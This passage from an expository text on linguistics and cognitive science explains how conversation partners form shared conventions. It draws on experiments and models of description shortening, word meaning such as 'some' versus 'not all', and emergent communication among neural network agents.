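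Learning also reduces the conflict between being understood and keeping to habit. In Kang and colleagues' model, ordinary English first gives the speaker a payoff of 0.28, which rises to 0.70 × 0.514 = 0.36 after two successes with "pale". Their most accurate method relied on unusual messages, which would also have become more habitual if the networks had kept learning.

A weakness of the rule is that it gives the speaker one set of habits for everybody, so any habit she learns with one friend will carry over to her conversations with strangers.

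### From one partner to a community

People adjust their wording when they change conversation partners. In a common experiment, a speaker repeatedly describes the same abstract figures so that a listener can pick them out. She may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, just say "martini". In 1992, Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. Listeners picked the wrong figure only about 2.3% of the time.

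Rewarding whatever worked can't easily explain why speakers shorten their descriptions, because success with a long description should make the speaker repeat it. Practice doesn't explain it either. When Michel Hupet and Yves Chantraine asked people to describe the same figures repeatedly for someone who would read the descriptions later, the descriptions didn't get shorter, and some grew longer. But speakers do shorten their descriptions for a silent listener if they can see that he is choosing correctly, and keep the longer ones if they see him making mistakes.

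Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain these findings by what speakers infer about their partners. A speaker in their model has beliefs at two levels. Θ stands for how people in the community generally use words, including how much they differ, and φₖ for how one partner, k, uses them. After observing that partner's behaviour, Dₖ, she updates both:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

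The first factor is how well a possible set of meanings explains what the partner did, the second is how likely someone in such a community is to have those meanings, and the third is what she already believed about the community. She has no data Dₖ on a new partner, so she starts from her beliefs about the community.

In the model, speakers give long first descriptions in case the listener misunderstands some of the words. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, a speaker wants one of two objects and knows two words she could use. She thinks there is a 55% chance, for each word, that her listener will take it to mean the object she wants. She can say one word or both. Her payoff is 0.76 times the average logarithm of the probability he gives to the right object, minus 0.24 for each word she says. Suppose he gives the right object a probability of 99% if he understands her and 1% if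 he misunderstands. If she says both words and he takes them to mean different objects, he ignores them and gives each object 50%.

| Chance that each word means what she intends | Payoff from one word | Payoff from both |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | −1.82 | −1.45 |
| 95% | −0.42 | −0.55 |

At first the second word is worth the speaker's effort because it makes a serious misunderstanding less likely. Each success makes her more confident in both words, and she drops one when her confidence reaches about 89%.

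A speaker learns little about the community from one partner, who may just have unusual habits, so she returns to longer descriptions with her second partner. If several partners use the same short name, she starts to expect it from strangers. A speaker with a single set of habits would never go back to longer descriptions, and one who learned about each partner separately would start every conversation with equally long ones.

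To test this, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn, typing descriptions of the same four figures for 16 turns with each partner. Descriptions got shorter with each repetition (an estimated change of −0.19 on a logarithmic scale) and longer when the partner changed (+0.43), but first descriptions got shorter from one partner to the next (−0.20). If these are natural logarithms, the changes are about −17%, +54% and −18%.

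Practice at describing figures could explain why the first descriptions got shorter, but not why people who weren't playing together came to use more of the same words, or why different groups settled on different words. The design made it unusually safe to generalise from earlier partners to a new one, because by the third round each person's new partner had already played with both of that person's previous partners. People in a large town can't count on that. Hawkins and colleagues expect people to generalise differently if they think a community has many newcomers.

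### Which distinctions get a name?

A conversation can also change how finely words divide the world. In another experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, 278 people played in pairs with 16 invented words, such as "niwa", and eight objects, including squares in two shades of blue and two of red. Some pairs always had to distinguish similar objects, such as the two blue squares, while others only had to tell blue from red, or striped from spotted.

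Pairs who needed fine distinctions used an average of 8.3 different words in each block of 16 turns, and the others used 5.5. Afterwards, people in the first group most often reported eight words, one for each object, while people in the second group most often reported four, for red, blue, striped and spotted. When only some turns needed a fine distinction, people used 7.9 words, almost as many as when every turn needed one.

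A speaker who often sees a white cup and a cream cup together should therefore come to call the cream cup "pale", while a speaker who usually sees the cream cup beside a red one can keep calling it "white". The invented rule does not account for this difference because it changes a speaker's habit without recording which other cup was there.

### Why doesn't "some" mean "not all"?

If successful reasoning always turned into habit, very common inferences should have become part of the words' meanings long ago. Someone who says "I own some of Johnny Cash's albums" usually gives the impression that she doesn't own them all. But most linguists think "some" just means "at least some", and that listeners infer "not all" from her choice not to say "all".

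Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij (2018), in *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, ask how this division of labour could have arisen. In their model, a person's type combines a set of word meanings with a way of using them, either literally or with one step of reasoning about the other person. The share xᵢ of each type i changes from one generation to the next by the formula

x′ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ Qⱼᵢ / Φ

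Here fⱼ is how well type j communicates with the current population, and Φ is the population's average success. Qⱼᵢ is the probability that someone who learns from a person of type j becomes type i. Learners hear only what people say in various situations, so they have to guess both its meaning and the reasoning behind it.

Suppose "some but not all" and "all" are equally likely to be true, and speakers almost always choose the option that looks best to them. Two people of the same type then understand each other this often:

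| Meaning of "some" | Way of using it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| at least some | literal | 63% |
| at least some | one step of reasoning | 83% |
| some but not all | literal | 100% |

The narrow meaning of "some" gives the best communication, but it is harder to learn. Brochhagen and colleagues score a meaning's complexity by the basic logical operations needed to build it. "At least some" scores 4 and "some but not all" scores 8. Under their formula, learners start out thinking a vocabulary with the broad "some" is 2.3 times as likely as the same vocabulary with the narrow one. A speaker who has the broad meaning but reasons about the listener says "some" when only some is true and "all" when all is true, just as a speaker with the narrow meaning does. What learners hear therefore doesn't establish which meaning the speaker has, so the simpler one has the advantage.

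The full simulations had 432 types and ran for 50 generations. When only success mattered, and speakers reliably chose the best message, the most common type had the narrow meaning in 913 of 1,000 populations and combined the broad meaning with reasoning in only 11. When only learning mattered, and learners tended to adopt the most probable explanation, the most common type combined the broad meaning with reasoning in all 1,000. But each population split almost equally between six versions of this combination, which assigned the words to the meanings differently, so people with different versions couldn't fully understand each other. When both success and learning mattered, a single version could take over most of the population.

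This result depends on how the model measures simplicity. Brochhagen and colleagues acknowledge that adding one basic operation could turn one of their most complex meanings into one of the simplest. They also assume that reasoning takes no effort, although experiments suggest it does. If reasoning does take effort, they expect people to turn frequent inferences into fixed meanings, which saves reasoning, and to leave rare ones as inferences, which keeps the vocabulary easy to learn. By that argument, whether "pale" comes to mean "cream" depends on how often people have to tell those two cups apart.

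### Copying as well as understanding

In Kang and colleagues' model, one network only speaks and the other only listens, so training gives neither an incentive to adopt the other's way of talking. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of networks that take both roles in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. In each round, two agents see the same set of images or colours. The speaker sends one of 100 initially meaningless symbols, and the listener picks an item. Each agent then updates its own network without access to any other agent's.

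The speaker learns only from successes, as in the cups example. The listener always learns which item was right, and adjusts its network to reduce

−log P(right item | symbol) − 0.2 × log P(symbol | right item)

The first part rewards understanding the speaker. The second rewards copying, because it makes the listener more likely to choose the same symbol when it speaks. The table gives results for populations of ten agents after two million rounds. "Agreement" is the probability that two agents would use the same symbol in the same situation, and the last column gives the number of symbols that make up 95% of messages.

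| Task and training | Success | Agreement | Symbols in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours: understanding and copying | 99.1% | 93.2% | 9 |
| Colours: understanding only | 99.5% | 76.5% | 21 |
| Colours: fixed roles, no copying | 97.4% | 5.8% | 30 |
| Faces: understanding and copying | 97.4% | 82.7% | 36 |
| Faces: understanding only | 98.6% | 68.4% | 77 |
| Faces: fixed roles, no copying | 88.5% | 13.8% | 62 |

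Copying slightly reduced success in both tasks but greatly increased agreement. Taking turns mattered even more. With fixed roles, each speaker developed its own code and the listeners learned all of them, so agents could understand each other well without sharing a language. Adding the copying objective to these agents raised their agreement on faces only from 13.8% to 18.9%. High accuracy between Kang and colleagues' two networks therefore doesn't show that a larger group would develop common habits.

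Shared habits also help newcomers. Toquebiau and colleagues added a new listener to populations of 100 agents that had reached 95% success on colours. The listener needed about 10,000 rounds on average to reach the same level if the others had trained without copying, but fewer than 5,000 if copying had counted as much as understanding. The method also worked in a population of 1,000, which reached 95.9% success and 92.0% agreement on a task with everyday photographs.

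These agents don't know who they are talking to, so, unlike Hawkins and colleagues' speakers, they can't keep separate expectations for each partner. They also can't shorten a description, because every message is a single symbol.

### When shorter wording becomes a private code

Feedback lets two partners shorten a long description to "martini," which saves them time, but Hawkins and colleagues note that people who missed the start of a conversation often can't follow the short names. This does little harm between friends, but it matters more when a doctor uses shorthand shared with a colleague to talk to a patient, or when a team has to train a new member.

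Mixing partners helps prevent private codes. When Toquebiau and colleagues kept pairs of agents together for more rounds before they changed partners, success across the population fell. Hawkins and colleagues' groups of four shared more wording as they changed partners, and agreement within each pair did not fall.

Feedback can also confuse the partners. Suppose the speaker says "pale" for the cream cup and the listener hands over the white one. She learns that he takes "pale" to mean white, and he learns that she uses it for cream. If both adapt fully, they will misunderstand each other again next time. Hawkins and colleagues' simulated speakers and listeners recover in part because recent evidence counts for more. Each turn reduces the weight of older evidence by a fifth, so after ten turns a misunderstanding has about a tenth of its original weight. Toquebiau and colleagues avoid the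 problem by having only the listener adapt after a failure.

Success can be just as misleading. In the earlier example where the players' habits conflicted, the iterated best response model led them to reversed English. Under the invented rule, a speaker who succeeded four times with "pale" for the white cup would adopt that usage as her default, and would then confuse anyone who used the words normally. If she kept separate expectations for each partner, she could use the reversed code with this listener and ordinary English with everyone else. Young children seem to make a similar distinction, and may not expect other people to call a ball a "dog" when one speaker does.
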